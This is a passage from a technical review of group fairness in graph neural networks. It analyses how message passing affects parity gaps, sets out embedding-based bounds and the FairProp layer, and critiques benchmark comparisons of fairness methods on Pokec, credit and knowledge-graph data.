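The factor $f = p_A + p_B - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so one round of averaging never widens the gap. In network 1 the factor is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which reduces the gap from 2 to 2/3. In network 2 it is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, which reduces the gap from 2 to 1. The one-hop gap of Marey, Viard and Laclau is the absolute value of this factor. The factor is zero whenever both groups have the same average mix of contacts, whether that mix is half and half or follows population shares.

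The result depends on neighbours being typical. Suppose group A is a star in which the central person has the value 1 and three others, who know only the centre, have 0. Everyone in group B has 0. The gap starts at 1/4. After averaging, the centre has 0 and the other three have 1, so the gap is 3/4, even though no edge crosses between the groups and $f$ is 1. The gap tripled because the person with the most contacts had an unusual value.

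A zero factor also guarantees equal group means for only the first round, unless each person's neighbourhood is balanced individually. In another graph of the same eight people, persons 1 and 2 know only each other, person 3 knows persons 5 and 6, person 4 knows persons 7 and 8, and the edges 5-6 and 7-8 are also present. The average own-group share is 1/2 in both groups, so $f = 0$. With the usual features of +1 and −1, the first round gives group A the values +1, +1, −1 and −1 and everyone in group B the value 0. The means are equal, but anyone with a nonzero value must be in group A. The second round gives group A the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 and everyone in group B −1/2, so the gap between the means rises to 1. If every neighbourhood had been split evenly between the groups, everyone would have reached 0 in the first round and stayed there.

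Real models also multiply the averages by learned weights, which can widen a small remaining gap. This may partly explain why balancing neighbourhoods with FairNeigh lowered the parity gap on some networks and raised it on others. In Marey, Perez and colleagues' synthetic networks, by contrast, network structure predicted link fairness almost perfectly.

### Why a smaller gap can be easier to detect

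As the first section showed, averaging also shrinks the variation within each group, so it can make the groups easier to tell apart even when the gap narrows. For groups with different own-group shares, if everyone has $d$ neighbours in fixed proportions and their values vary independently, the ratio of gap to standard deviation is multiplied by $|f|\sqrt{d}$. The groups become easier to separate when

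$$d f^2 > 1$$

When both groups have an own-group share of 0.8, $f$ is 0.6 and the condition is $0.36d > 1$, which holds with three or more neighbours. When a 10% minority has an own-group share of 0.55 and the majority has a share of 0.95, $f$ is 0.5 and the condition holds with five or more.

In network 1, with three neighbours and $f = 1/3$, the left side is 1/3, so a noisy feature would become less revealing. If the average also includes each person's own value, there are four values and the factor is 1/2, so the left side is exactly 1 and the feature stays as revealing as before. Including a person's own value can therefore decide whether a round of message passing helps or hurts.

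In most networks the proportions vary by chance from person to person, which adds noise. If each neighbour independently belongs to the person's own group with probability $p$ and the original gap is $\delta$, the condition becomes

$$d f^2 > 1 + p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$, this requires four neighbours if the gap is one standard deviation and seven if it is three standard deviations. Message passing therefore strengthens weak proxies for the group more easily than strong ones.

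Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, gave an early proof of this effect. They assumed bell-shaped features with the same spread in both groups and a network with random edges, and measured bias by an upper limit on the mutual information between features and group. Bias rises if

$$(\nu_1 - \nu_2)^2 \min(\zeta_1, \zeta_2) > 1$$

$\nu_1 - \nu_2$ is the factor by which averaging shrinks the gap between the means, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the expected numbers of people in each average, including the person concerned. The printed definitions of $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ have the wrong denominators, but the approximations for large networks are correct. This condition is $df^2 > 1$ with the person's own value included. It is slightly too easy to satisfy because the edges are random and it has no term for the resulting chance variation in the mix. In the paper's simulations $\delta^2/\sigma^2$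 is 2, and for $p = 0.8$ adding this term would raise the threshold from 2.8 people to 3.7.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that message passing adds more bias in denser networks, which follows from the larger $d$. They also conclude that it adds more when the groups are of similar size, but this is partly because they hold the homophily ratio constant. A ratio of 0.8 means strong separation for two equal groups ($f = 0.6$). For groups of 90% and 10% with the same number of contacts per person, it is slightly below the 0.82 expected from random mixing, and $f$ is −0.11.

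A test of the effect on real data compared four standard graph models with a neural network that ignored the edges. On Pokec-z, where 95% of edges joined people from the same region, the parity gap by region was 1.6 points without the edges and 2.4 to 4.8 points with them. On Pokec-n, it was 1.5 points without them and 2.0 to 3.7 with them. The gap was larger with the edges in all eight comparisons, but with five runs each and standard deviations of up to 2.4 points, some of the differences could be noise. On a network of basketball players with a homophily ratio of 72% by nationality, the edges made no consistent difference.

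### What independent embeddings guarantee

The second step has a stronger guarantee. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the final layer selects a person with embedding $z$. The selection rate in group $s$ is

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, q(z)$$

If the embeddings have the same distribution in both groups, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the statistical parity gap is zero. The argument doesn't depend on $q$, so it applies to every later use of the embeddings.

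A similar guarantee holds when independence is only approximate. No choice of $q$ can produce a parity gap larger than

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left| P(z \mid A) - P(z \mid B) \right|$$

which is known as the total variation distance. The best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of $(1 + TV)/2$. If no probe could exceed 60%, the parity gap of every classifier built on the embeddings would be at most 20 points. This limit requires the best possible probe, not just the ones an analyst has trained.

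The guarantee doesn't extend to equal opportunity. Suppose persons 1, 2, 7 and 8 have an embedding of +1/2 and the other four have −1/2. Half of each group has each value, so the embedding is independent of the group. A model that selects everyone above 0 satisfies parity, but it selects two of the three qualified people in group A and misses person 5, the only qualified person in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 2/3. To guarantee equal opportunity for every later use, the embeddings would have to be independent of the group among qualified people, which requires the true labels.

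The guarantee also applies only to predictions that use the embedding alone. Suppose a person's embedding and their postcode type each take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability in both groups, but the two values match for everyone in group A and differ for everyone in group B. A model with access to both values can then identify everyone's group, even though neither value is informative by itself. A product that combines shared embeddings with its own data therefore needs a separate fairness test.

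Embeddings that are independent of group guarantee dyadic parity in link prediction if pairs are drawn at random from the whole population, but a site draws its candidates from people who are not yet connected. In network 1, let the odd-numbered people have an embedding of 1 and the even-numbered people 0, which makes the embedding independent of group. Suppose a model recommends a link when two people's embeddings match. All four unlinked within-group pairs match (1-3, 2-4, 5-7 and 6-8), but only four of the 12 unlinked cross-group pairs do, because the other four matching cross-group pairs are already linked. The dyadic parity gap among candidates is 67 percentage points.

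### Bounds from group means and spread

Because full independence is hard to achieve or verify, several researchers have bounded the parity gap using simpler properties of the embeddings. The newest bounds, by Kariotakis and Konar (October 2026), cover classification, link prediction and regression (predicting a number for each node) with any number of groups. They use $\delta$, the largest distance between two groups' mean embeddings, and $C_k$, the covariance matrix of the embeddings within group $k$, which measures their spread.

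For binary classification with a final layer $W$, the gap between the groups' average scores satisfies

$$\max_{k,l} |\bar p_k - \bar p_l| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt 2}\Big( \|W\|\,\delta + 2 \max_k \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W C_k W^\top)} \Big)$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that the layer can stretch any vector. This is the soft gap, not the gap in yes-or-no decisions. For links, with scores $\sigma(h_v^\top \Sigma h_u)$ and embeddings no longer than $Q$, the dyadic parity gap satisfies

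$$\Delta_{\text{dyadic}} \;\le\; \frac{Q\,\|\Sigma\|}{4}\Big( 2\delta + \sum_k (2\alpha_k + w_k)\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C_k)} \Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that weights the embedding dimensions. For group $k$, $\alpha_k$ is its share of all within-group pairs, and $w_k$ measures how often it appears in cross-group pairs. For regression, the gap between average predictions is at most $\|W\|\,\delta$.

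Only the regression bound has no term for spread. A linear layer's average output depends only on its average input, so groups with equal average inputs get equal average outputs. A nonlinear function such as $\sigma$ doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, before $\sigma$ is applied, everyone in group A has a value of 2, while half of group B has −1 and the other half has 5, so both means are 2. After $\sigma$ is applied, the average score is 0.88 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and a threshold of 0.5 selects all of group A but only half of group B.

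Link scores behave in the same way. Before $\sigma$ is applied, the average score for random pairs depends only on the group means, so equal means are enough to make the averages equal. Once $\sigma$ is applied, the average also depends on spread. Earlier bounds, including the one by Li, Wang and colleagues for FairAdj, apply only to scores before $\sigma$, so they do not cover the probability that a site uses.

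Even for regression, equal average predictions across groups don't guarantee that predictions are independent of group. Kariotakis and Konar define parity as this independence but measure only the difference in average predictions, so their measure has the same weakness as the soft gap.

The classification bound is also too loose to certify a useful model. Even with equal means and the most favourable form of $W$, it limits the gap to 10 points only if the standard deviation of the log-odds within each group is at most 0.2. Scores would then have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the model would barely distinguish between applicants. The bounds are more useful for identifying what to control than for proving that a model is fair.

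These bounds still improve on earlier ones. The closest earlier bound for classification comes from FairGAT, a method that adjusts the weights in an attention network, and its term for spread grows with the square root of the number of nodes. In *FairWire*, Kose and Shen (2024) derived a bound for links that has the same weakness but starts one level earlier, from the edges. For each group, it compares the numbers of within-group and cross-group edges with the groups' sizes. The edge terms vanish when these numbers match those expected from random mixing.

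Kose and Shen's analysis adds up the neighbours' values, whereas the calculation above averages them. With sums, the gap between group means is 2 in both example networks. The edge terms of the bound also come to 2 in both, because they depend only on edge totals. With averages, the gaps are 2/3 and 1. Graph-level counts are therefore enough for a model that sums, but the gap in a model that averages also depends on how the cross-group edges are distributed among people.

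The bound's remaining term is $2\sqrt{N}$ times the largest deviation of any node's value from the average, where $N$ is the number of nodes. For a network of 68,000 people, the multiplier is about 520. So even when random mixing brings the edge terms to zero, the bound doesn't guarantee a small gap. Kose and Shen turned the edge terms into a penalty on predicted links, and this penalty reduces the gap in practice.

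### The FairProp layer

Kariotakis and Konar control the group means inside message passing. Their method, FairProp, builds on APPNP, a model in which an ordinary neural network first computes a vector for each node from its features alone, and message passing then smooths these vectors over the network. FairProp works as follows:

1. Each node's vector moves towards a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' vectors, with a small weight $\gamma$, usually 0.1, on the starting vector.
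2. The layer calculates the mean vector of each group and of the whole network.
3. It shifts every node by the difference, $h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar h - \bar h_{s(v)}$, so that all groups have the same mean.
4. The three steps repeat, ten times in the experiments.

In network 2, one round of averaging over neighbours gives group A the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/2. The shift subtracts 1/2 from group A and adds 1/2 to group B. Persons 1, 2, 7 and 8 are then at +1/2 and the others at −1/2. This is the embedding from the example above that satisfies parity but misses person 5. The shift makes the two groups' full distributions equal here, but in general it equalises only their means.

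A single shift after the last round would also equalise the group means, but it would move every vector in a group by the same amount. Shifting in every round spreads the correction through the network, so the vectors of people deep inside their group move more than those of people with many contacts in the other group. Kariotakis and Konar prove that shifting in every round converges to the smoothest set of vectors with equal group means.

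They also argue that a single shift is itself unfair, because a small minority moves much further than the majority and so bears almost the entire burden. The distances alone don't show this. Moving a 10% minority by 0.9 and the majority by −0.1 is the same as moving only the minority by 1 and then everyone by −0.1, and a model can undo a common shift by changing its intercept. Whether the minority's predictions get worse has to be measured.

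Making the group means equal does not change the second term of the bounds, so Kariotakis and Konar also tried penalising the spread within groups. In link prediction, this penalty eliminated the parity gap only when it was so strong that the AUC collapsed, because it pulls all embeddings towards a single point. Their main results therefore use only the shift.

FairProp was compared with 18 other methods, though not every method suited every task. The table shows accuracy for classification, AUC for link prediction and the parity gap in percentage points.

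| Data | APPNP | FairProp | Smallest gap among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by age | 80.9%, gap 3.5 | 80.8%, gap 0.4 | FairSAD: 78.1%, gap 0.4 |
| Recidivism, by race | 67.1%, gap 18.4 | 66.8%, gap 3.5 | FairGP: 68.0%, gap 6.4 |
| Pokec-z, by gender | 67.6%, gap 5.2 | 67.2%, gap 0.7 | FairGAT: 69.4%, gap 2.0 |
| Pokec-n, by gender | 67.7%, gap 6.6 | 67.3%, gap 0.2 | FMP: 65.3%, gap 1.7 |
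| Cora links | 0.908, gap 3.1 | 0.897, gap 0.3 | FairWire: 0.811, gap 0.0 |
| Citeseer links | 0.885, gap 1.4 | 0.875, gap 0.2 | FairWire: 0.817, gap 0.0 |
| PubMed links | 0.957, gap 8.1 | 0.942, gap 0.3 | FairWire: 0.917, gap 0.1 |

In classification, FairProp had the smallest gap on all four data sets, tied with FairSAD on credit. The bound doesn't cover these hard gaps, so the results are better than the theory guarantees. But they concern only parity, and the example from network 2 shows that the same shift can leave a large equal opportunity gap.

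The link results are weaker evidence about people, because the three networks consist of academic papers, grouped by whether their topic has an odd or an even number in the data set. This grouping is probably part of the reason the unmodified model's gap on Cora was only 3 points, compared with a starting gap of 37 in FairNeigh's test, which used the seven topics as groups.

For regression, FairProp's gap was zero to three decimal places on all three data sets, as the bound predicts. The average error hardly changed on the two Pokec networks but rose from 0.404 to 0.481 on the German credit data. Allowing a small difference between the means lowered that error to 0.448. A gap of exactly zero is realistic only if the layer equalises the means over the same people used to measure the gap.

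### Fair predictions from embeddings that reveal the group

Fairness doesn't carry back from predictions to embeddings. A final layer uses only some of the information in an embedding, so it can make fair decisions while the rest of the vector reveals everyone's group. Suppose each person's embedding has two numbers. The first is their group (+1 or −1), and the second is 1 for the odd-numbered people and 0 for the others. A model that selects people by the second number picks two from each group and has a parity gap of zero, but a probe can still identify everyone's group from the first number.

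Some methods produce this situation by design, including FairSplit and the use of separate thresholds for each group, which leaves the embeddings unchanged. Equalising the means doesn't rule it out, because the groups can still differ in spread. A company that has tested one product for parity therefore knows little about parity in a second product that uses the same embeddings.

The table shows the two example networks at all four levels. Each person's embedding is the average of their neighbours' values, not including the person's own value, and the model selects everyone whose embedding is above the cut-off.

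| Level | Measure | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Homophily ratio | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Graph | Assortativity | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neighbourhood | Average own-group share | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Neighbourhood | Average entropy | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| Embedding | Gap between group means | 0.67 | 1 |
| Embedding | AUC of the probe | 1 | 0.875 |
| Prediction | Parity gap, cut-off at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction | Parity gap, cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
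| Prediction | Equal opportunity gap, cut-off at 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Prediction | Equal opportunity gap, cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |

The graph measures can't separate the networks. Both neighbourhood measures favour network 1, the embedding measures disagree, and the predictions favour network 2 at one cut-off and network 1 at the other. (Network 1's perfect result at 0.5 is of no practical use, because nobody is selected.)

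Each embedding measure corresponds to a different summary of these parity gaps. In network 1, the parity gap is 1 for cut-offs between −1/3 and 1/3 and 0 elsewhere. In network 2, it is 0.5 for every cut-off between −1 and 1. The average gap over cut-offs from −1 to 1 is 1/3 in network 1 and 1/2 in network 2, which ranks the networks in the same order as the gaps between the means. The largest gap is 1 in network 1 and 0.5 in network 2, which ranks them in the same order as the probe's AUC. If the cut-off is undecided or likely to change, the largest gap is the safer measure to use, and by that measure network 2 is fairer.

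### People whose neighbourhoods differ from the training data

A model can also be fair for most people and unfair for those with unusual neighbourhoods. Studies of this problem measure homophily by class label, such as whether someone repays a loan, rather than by group. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods*, linked statistical parity and equal opportunity to how similar a node is to its immediate neighbours. Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, then examined what happens when a model makes predictions for people whose share of same-class neighbours was rare in training.

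Their theorem considers a model trained on data in which class and group coincide completely, so it learns to treat the group as evidence for the class. Two people of the same class but different groups then receive different scores. Let $d$ be the number of neighbours, $h$ the share of same-class neighbours in training and $h + \alpha$ the share for the two people in question. The difference between their scores is proportional to

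$$\frac{1 + d(2h + 2\alpha - 1)}{1 + d(2h - 1)}$$

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the scores differ when $\alpha$ is not zero and that the difference grows as $\alpha$ moves away from zero in either direction. Their own formula contradicts this. At $\alpha = 0$ the fraction is 1, so the two people are already treated differently without any shift. With $d = 10$ and $h = 0.8$, the fraction is $(7 + 20\alpha)/7$:

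| Share of same-class neighbours | Shift $\alpha$ | Difference relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.2 | 1.57 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | −1 |

A downward shift first shrinks the difference, removes it at a share of 0.45 and then reverses it. The difference is larger than it was without a shift only when the share is below 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the paper's main experimental finding, that unfairness tends to rise for people with few same-class neighbours in networks where most people have many.

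Loveland and Koutra built three data sets: contributors to the crowdsourcing site Toloka (predicting bans, with language as the sensitive attribute), students on Facebook (predicting field of study, with gender as the sensitive attribute) and Pokec users (predicting occupation, also with gender). For each, they trained seven models on an ordinary random split and on a split that put people whose share of same-class neighbours was unusual into the test set. On average, the parity gap was 6.3 points higher with the second split. It rose by 13.6 points on Pokec and 8.6 on Toloka, and fell by 3.4 on Facebook, where the test set differed least from the training data. This order fits the idea that larger differences between training and test data do more harm, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

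The headline figure of 24% is the largest single increase, and comes from a version of FairGNN on Pokec. Loveland and Koutra report each model's parity gap minus that of a neural network that ignores the edges. This difference went from −70 points to −46 for the FairGNN model, which was therefore still much fairer than the network without edges. The 24-point change could mean that the graph model became less fair, that the network without edges became fairer on the second test set, or both. Publishing the gaps before subtraction would show which.

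They also rewired the three networks to control the share of same-class neighbours while keeping the size of the shift roughly constant. The gap rose by 8.8 points on average in networks with mostly same-class edges and fell by 5.4 in those with mostly cross-class edges. This is better evidence that the type of network matters, because the rewiring started from the same people and features each time.

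It is unclear whether fairness training protects people with unusual neighbourhoods. On the original networks, the gap rose by an average of 7.8 points for the four models with fairness training and 4.1 for the three without. On the rewired networks, it fell by 1.8 points with fairness training and rose by 6.4 without. An analyst can check this by computing the parity gap separately for people with low, medium and high shares of same-class neighbours.

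## What training for fairness costs in accuracy and in other fairness measures

Most fairness methods have a setting that controls how strongly they enforce fairness, such as the weight $\lambda$ of a penalty. A higher weight usually narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy, so the loss in accuracy depends on the setting as well as the method.

### Trade-off curves

To see the full range of trade-offs, a researcher trains the model at many settings and plots each version's accuracy against its fairness gap. The versions that no other version beats on both measures form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

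A row in a results table is one point near a method's trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness. Suppose method X has 70% accuracy and a parity gap of 4 points, while method Y has 68% and 2 points. If a stronger fairness setting would give X 69% accuracy with a 2-point gap, X is the better method for anyone who wants a gap that small, but the table doesn't show this. A row that is better on both measures only shows that one setting of a method beats one setting of another. A better comparison fixes the largest acceptable gap and compares accuracy there. Researchers should choose the settings using validation data, because the best of many noisy test results overstates how good a method is.

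A simple baseline helps to judge a reduction in the gap. Anyone can narrow a gap by ignoring the model for a random share $q$ of people and giving all of them the same answer. If the model has accuracy $a$ and gap $g$, and this fixed answer is right for a share $p$ of people, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a + q\,p, \qquad \text{gap} = (1-q)\,g$$

The equal opportunity gap shrinks by the same factor. Reaching a smaller gap $g'$ with this random override requires $q = 1 - g'/g$, which leaves an accuracy of $p + (g'/g)(a - p)$. A fairness method is only worth using if it is more accurate than this at the same gap.

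### Ten methods on seven data sets

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods, seven for group fairness and three for individual fairness, on seven networks of 1,000 to about 130,000 nodes. The researchers tuned each method by grid search, kept the settings with the lowest validation loss and averaged three runs.

The seven group-fairness methods completed 38 of the 49 possible tests and ran out of memory in the rest. In all 38, the parity gap was smaller than the corresponding ordinary model's. The AUC for the label fell in 23 tests and rose in 15. The table shows the AUC and the parity gap, in percentage points, for some of these tests. NIFTY trains a model to give similar results when the sensitive attribute changes, and EDITS alters the features and edges before training. DeepWalk learns embeddings from random walks, and CrossWalk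 is a version that steers the walks across group boundaries.

| Method | Pokec-z | German credit | Credit default | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph neural network | 0.642, gap 10.4 | 0.674, gap 32.4 | 0.626, gap 20.6 | 0.846, gap 8.5 |
| FairGNN | 0.695, gap 2.1 | 0.529, gap 14.2 | 0.567, gap 2.5 | 0.929, gap 7.5 |
| NIFTY | 0.626, gap 2.5 | 0.629, gap 0.3 | 0.619, gap 12.5 | 0.856, gap 7.9 |
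| FairVGNN | 0.712, gap 6.3 | 0.655, gap 3.1 | 0.688, gap 9.9 | 0.847, gap 6.5 |
| EDITS | out of memory | 0.600, gap 0.2 | 0.611, gap 10.7 | 0.923, gap 7.4 |
| DeepWalk | 0.665, gap 5.5 | 0.569, gap 10.4 | 0.536, gap 6.7 | 0.872, gap 6.5 |
| CrossWalk | 0.590, gap 1.8 | 0.514, gap 0.4 | 0.545, gap 6.4 | 0.829, gap 5.1 |

No method was best everywhere. FairGNN improved both measures on Pokec-z, but on German credit it lost most of its predictive power and still had a 14-point gap. CrossWalk nearly closed the gap on German credit, but its AUC there was barely better than chance. Some results were also unstable. FairGNN's 2.5-point gap on the credit default data had a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

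Dong and colleagues plotted only one trade-off curve in their main results, for FairGNN on the credit default data. The other comparisons show that these methods can reduce the parity gap, but they are weak evidence about which method is best because they are between single points.

The ranking also depended on the fairness measure. CrossWalk and Fairwalk ranked highest for parity and equal opportunity, while FairGNN and FairEdit did better when fairness was measured by the difference in prediction quality between groups. Dong and colleagues suggest that methods based on random walks avoid the bias in people's features because they don't use those features. Ignoring features also leaves less information for predicting the label.

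One measure of individual fairness adds up the differences between predictions for all pairs of people, weighted by how similar each pair is. InFoRM, which trains for this measure, reduced it on Pokec-z from 2.5 million to about 900, while the AUC fell from 0.665 to 0.605. Part of the reduction may be trivial, because the measure is zero when everyone has the same score.

Another measure is whether the people most similar to a given person before training still have the most similar predictions afterwards. REDRESS, which trains for this, raised the score on Pokec-n from 37 to 49 out of 100. But the first measure worsened, rising from about 5,500 to 190,000, so two versions of individual fairness can conflict.

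The researchers tested the individual-fairness methods separately from the group-fairness ones, so their comparison doesn't show how training for parity affects individual fairness. The two can conflict. For instance, if a lender uses a different threshold for each group, two applicants with the same score can receive different decisions.

Most methods also took longer to train than an ordinary graph neural network. EDITS and REDRESS were the slowest on the credit default data. EDITS optimises the structure of the entire graph, and REDRESS recalculates the similarity rankings in every pass over the training data. EDITS and FairEdit fitted into memory on only three of the seven data sets, which rules them out for most large platforms.

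### How rankings change on new data

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) tested whether such results carry over to new data. Knowledge graphs are databases of facts about people, places and things. Sasaki extracted the people from three of them and connected those with a recorded relationship, such as parent and child. For YAGO and DBpedia, the models predict whether someone worked in politics, government or academia rather than in the arts, and the groups compared are Western and non-Western nationalities. For Wikidata, they predict whether someone was a politician, and the groups are men and women.

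The benchmark tested ordinary training and seven fairness methods with four base architectures and three stopping rules. The next table shows accuracy and the parity gap for a graph convolutional network whose training stops at the highest accuracy. FairSIN is designed to neutralise the group information in the data, and undersampling drops some training examples. The second column is calculated from the published label counts.

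| Data | Same answer for everyone | Ordinary | FairGNN | FairDrop | FairSIN | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, small version | 50.3% | 68.6%, gap 7.1 | 68.1%, gap 3.0 | 68.8%, gap 10.6 | 68.9%, gap 6.5 | 65.0%, gap 1.8 |
| Pokec-z, large version | 70.8% | 90.1%, gap 6.3 | 87.6%, gap 6.7 | 89.1%, gap 9.8 | 89.5%, gap 6.2 | 88.0%, gap 4.4 |
| Credit | 77.9% | 78.2%, gap 3.8 | 78.3%, gap 4.0 | 78.0%, gap 1.4 | 78.6%, gap 4.9 | 78.1%, gap 2.2 |
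| YAGO | 51.9% | 69.9%, gap 24.4 | 66.5%, gap 18.8 | 61.6%, gap 12.5 | 71.1%, gap 22.1 | 69.5%, gap 23.6 |
| DBpedia | 61.1% | 54.9%, gap 10.0 | 56.7%, gap 13.9 | 56.0%, gap 7.1 | 60.0%, gap 18.0 | 56.7%, gap 11.9 |
| Wikidata | 66.8% | 67.1%, gap 2.0 | 66.5%, gap 0.2 | 66.7%, gap 2.0 | 73.0%, gap 21.1 | 72.2%, gap 19.5 |

FairDrop had the smallest gap in the table on YAGO and DBpedia but the largest on both versions of Pokec-z. FairGNN more than halved the gap on the small version of Pokec-z, but on the large version it was slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures. How methods rank on one network is therefore a poor predictor of how they rank on another, even when both networks come from the same site.

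One of the 2024 gains on the recidivism data is also in doubt. FairGNN's AUC was eight points above the ordinary network's, but in Sasaki's test the two had almost the same accuracy, 91.2% and 91.3%. The ordinary network probably performed below its best in the 2024 comparison.

### Small gaps from near-constant predictions

On Wikidata, a model that predicted "politician" for everyone would be right for 66.8% of the labelled people and have no gap. The ordinary network, FairGNN and FairDrop all had about this accuracy and gaps of at most 2 points, so they probably predicted the same label for nearly everyone. FairSIN and undersampling distinguished between people, but their gaps were about 20 points. Someone comparing only the gaps would choose FairGNN, even though its predictions are nearly useless here.

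Replacing FairSIN's predictions for a random 90% or so of people with "politician" would give an accuracy of 67.4% with a gap of 2.0 points. This is slightly better than the ordinary network or FairDrop.

FairDrop's result on YAGO looks similar. Overriding the ordinary network's predictions for about half of the people would reduce its gap to 12.5 points with an accuracy of 61.1%, close to FairDrop's 61.6%. FairDrop's accuracy also varied much more between runs than the other methods' did, which would be consistent with some runs being normal and others giving nearly everyone the same prediction. FairGNN's improvement on the small version of Pokec-z was real, however. It reached an accuracy of 68.1%, while overriding predictions to get the same gap would give only 58.0%.

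On the credit data, where Ye and colleagues had found that FairSIN approved nearly everyone, no method in the table beat always predicting the most common label by more than 0.7 points of accuracy. On DBpedia, every method was less accurate than this baseline, if the test data has the same mix of labels as the full data. Neither data set can show in this setting that a method preserves accuracy, because accuracy was barely above the baseline at best.

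Near-constant predictions also distort benchmark summaries. Sasaki counted each method's Pareto-optimal points on five measures, including two fairness gaps. On DBpedia, FairDrop had the most, with 17 of 42. But a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has zero on both gaps, so almost nothing can beat it on every measure. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a method is useful.

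The correlation between accuracy and the equal opportunity gap ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the three knowledge graphs, and from −0.52 to 0.62 on the six older data sets. Sasaki concludes that the trade-off is clearer in knowledge graphs. This is probably right, but models that make nearly the same prediction for every input also raise the correlation, because they have both low accuracy and a small gap.

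### The stopping rule and the base architecture

A model's fairness gap can change from one pass over the training data to the next, so the rule for choosing which version to keep can affect the final gap. Sasaki used three rules. The first keeps the version with the highest accuracy, and the second keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. The third scores each version by adding accuracy and F1 and subtracting half the sum of the two fairness gaps, then keeps the version with the highest score. The table shows how much of the variation in the parity gap each choice accounted for.

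| Type of network | Fairness method | Base architecture | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and recidivism records | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Social networks | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Knowledge graphs | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |

On knowledge graphs, the rule for when to stop training mattered about as much as the fairness method. Papers use different rules, which makes their results hard to compare. FairSIN's original code, for example, bases the stopping point partly on fairness. Comparing it with a network that stops training at the highest accuracy would attribute an effect of the stopping rule to the fairness method.

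The base architecture had little influence in that benchmark but made a large difference in another. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, trained eight models without any fairness method on Tolokers, a network of crowdsourcing workers. The models predict which workers the site banned, and the groups compared are workers with and without higher education. The first three models in the table are GCN (the standard convolutional network), GraphSAGE (which samples each node's neighbours) and GAT (the attentional network). The others learn from unlabelled graphs before training on this task.

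| Model | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Difference in AUC between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.748 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.756 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| GAT | 0.700 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| BGRL | 0.804 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| GIT | 0.767 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| GFT | 0.724 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| UniGraph2 | 0.693 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| GraphMAE | 0.689 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.7 |

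Switching from GCN to GAT lowered the parity gap by 7.8 points and the AUC by about five, which would look like a success if a new fairness method had produced it. Researchers who build a method on GAT and compare it with an ordinary GCN could therefore mistake the effect of the architecture for the effect of the method. They should compare the same architecture with and without the method, and include ordinary versions of other architectures as further baselines.

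It is doubtful that GAT is actually fairer. The four models with the lowest AUC have parity gaps of 1.1 to 2.1 points, and the other four have gaps of 6.6 to 9.7. But AUC differed between the two groups by at least 7.8 points in every model, so even the models with small parity gaps ranked workers much more accurately in one group than in the other.

One possible explanation is that the weaker models predict very few bans. A model that flags 2.0% of one group and 0.8% of the other has a parity gap of only 1.2 percentage points, even though members of the first group are two and a half times as likely to be flagged. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues list no selection rates for Tolokers.

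The two benchmarks' results are compatible because Sasaki's shares are averages over several networks, fairness methods and stopping rules. An architecture that has little influence on average can still have a large influence on a particular network.

### When fairness is cheap and when it is costly

The difference in base rates is a good first indication of how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity. Among the labelled people in Wikidata, 77% of men and 21% of women are politicians, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 56 points. The minimum error under parity derived earlier is correspondingly high. A rule that labels every man a politician and every woman a non-politician would be right for 77% of people, which is better than any model in the table. A weak model can therefore get much of its accuracy on this data from gender, and it loses that accuracy when the gap is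 removed.

On the small version of Pokec-z, by contrast, the base rates differ by only about three points, and FairGNN could remove more than half of the gap in predictions while losing half a point of accuracy. FairProp's accuracy losses on the larger Pokec data are similarly small, which is consistent with this result.

YAGO doesn't fit either pattern. Its base rates differ by only two points, so the labels don't make the ordinary network's 24-point gap unavoidable. A better method might remove most of the gap with little loss of accuracy, but the methods in the table either left most of it or lost a lot of accuracy. The available features may not be good enough to predict occupation without relying on nationality.

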